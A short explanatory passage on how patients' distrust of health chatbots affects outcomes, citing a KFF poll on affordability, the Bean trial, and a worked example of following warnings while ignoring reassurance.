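How much distrust harms patients depends on what they would use instead of a chatbot. In KFF's March poll, 19% of people who had used AI for health said a major reason was being unable to afford a provider, rising to 32% among those with household incomes below $40,000. If these people stop using chatbots, they may be left with a search engine, a relative's opinion or nothing. In the Bean trial, people with ordinary web access chose what to do about as well as people with a chatbot, so those who can search the web might lose little. They could lose more by giving up a newer chatbot that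 asked better questions.

Which answers people stop trusting also matters. Suppose that 100 people have symptoms that need emergency care, and 60 of them would go to the hospital without advice. A chatbot tells 80 of the 100 to go and wrongly reassures the other 20. If everyone follows its advice, 80 go, and if everyone ignores it, 60 go. But if people follow its warnings and ignore its reassurance, and 12 of the 20 it reassured would have gone anyway, 92 go. Ignoring reassurance also leads to more hospital visits by people who were never in danger, like the patient with reflux in the experiment by Landrum and colleagues.
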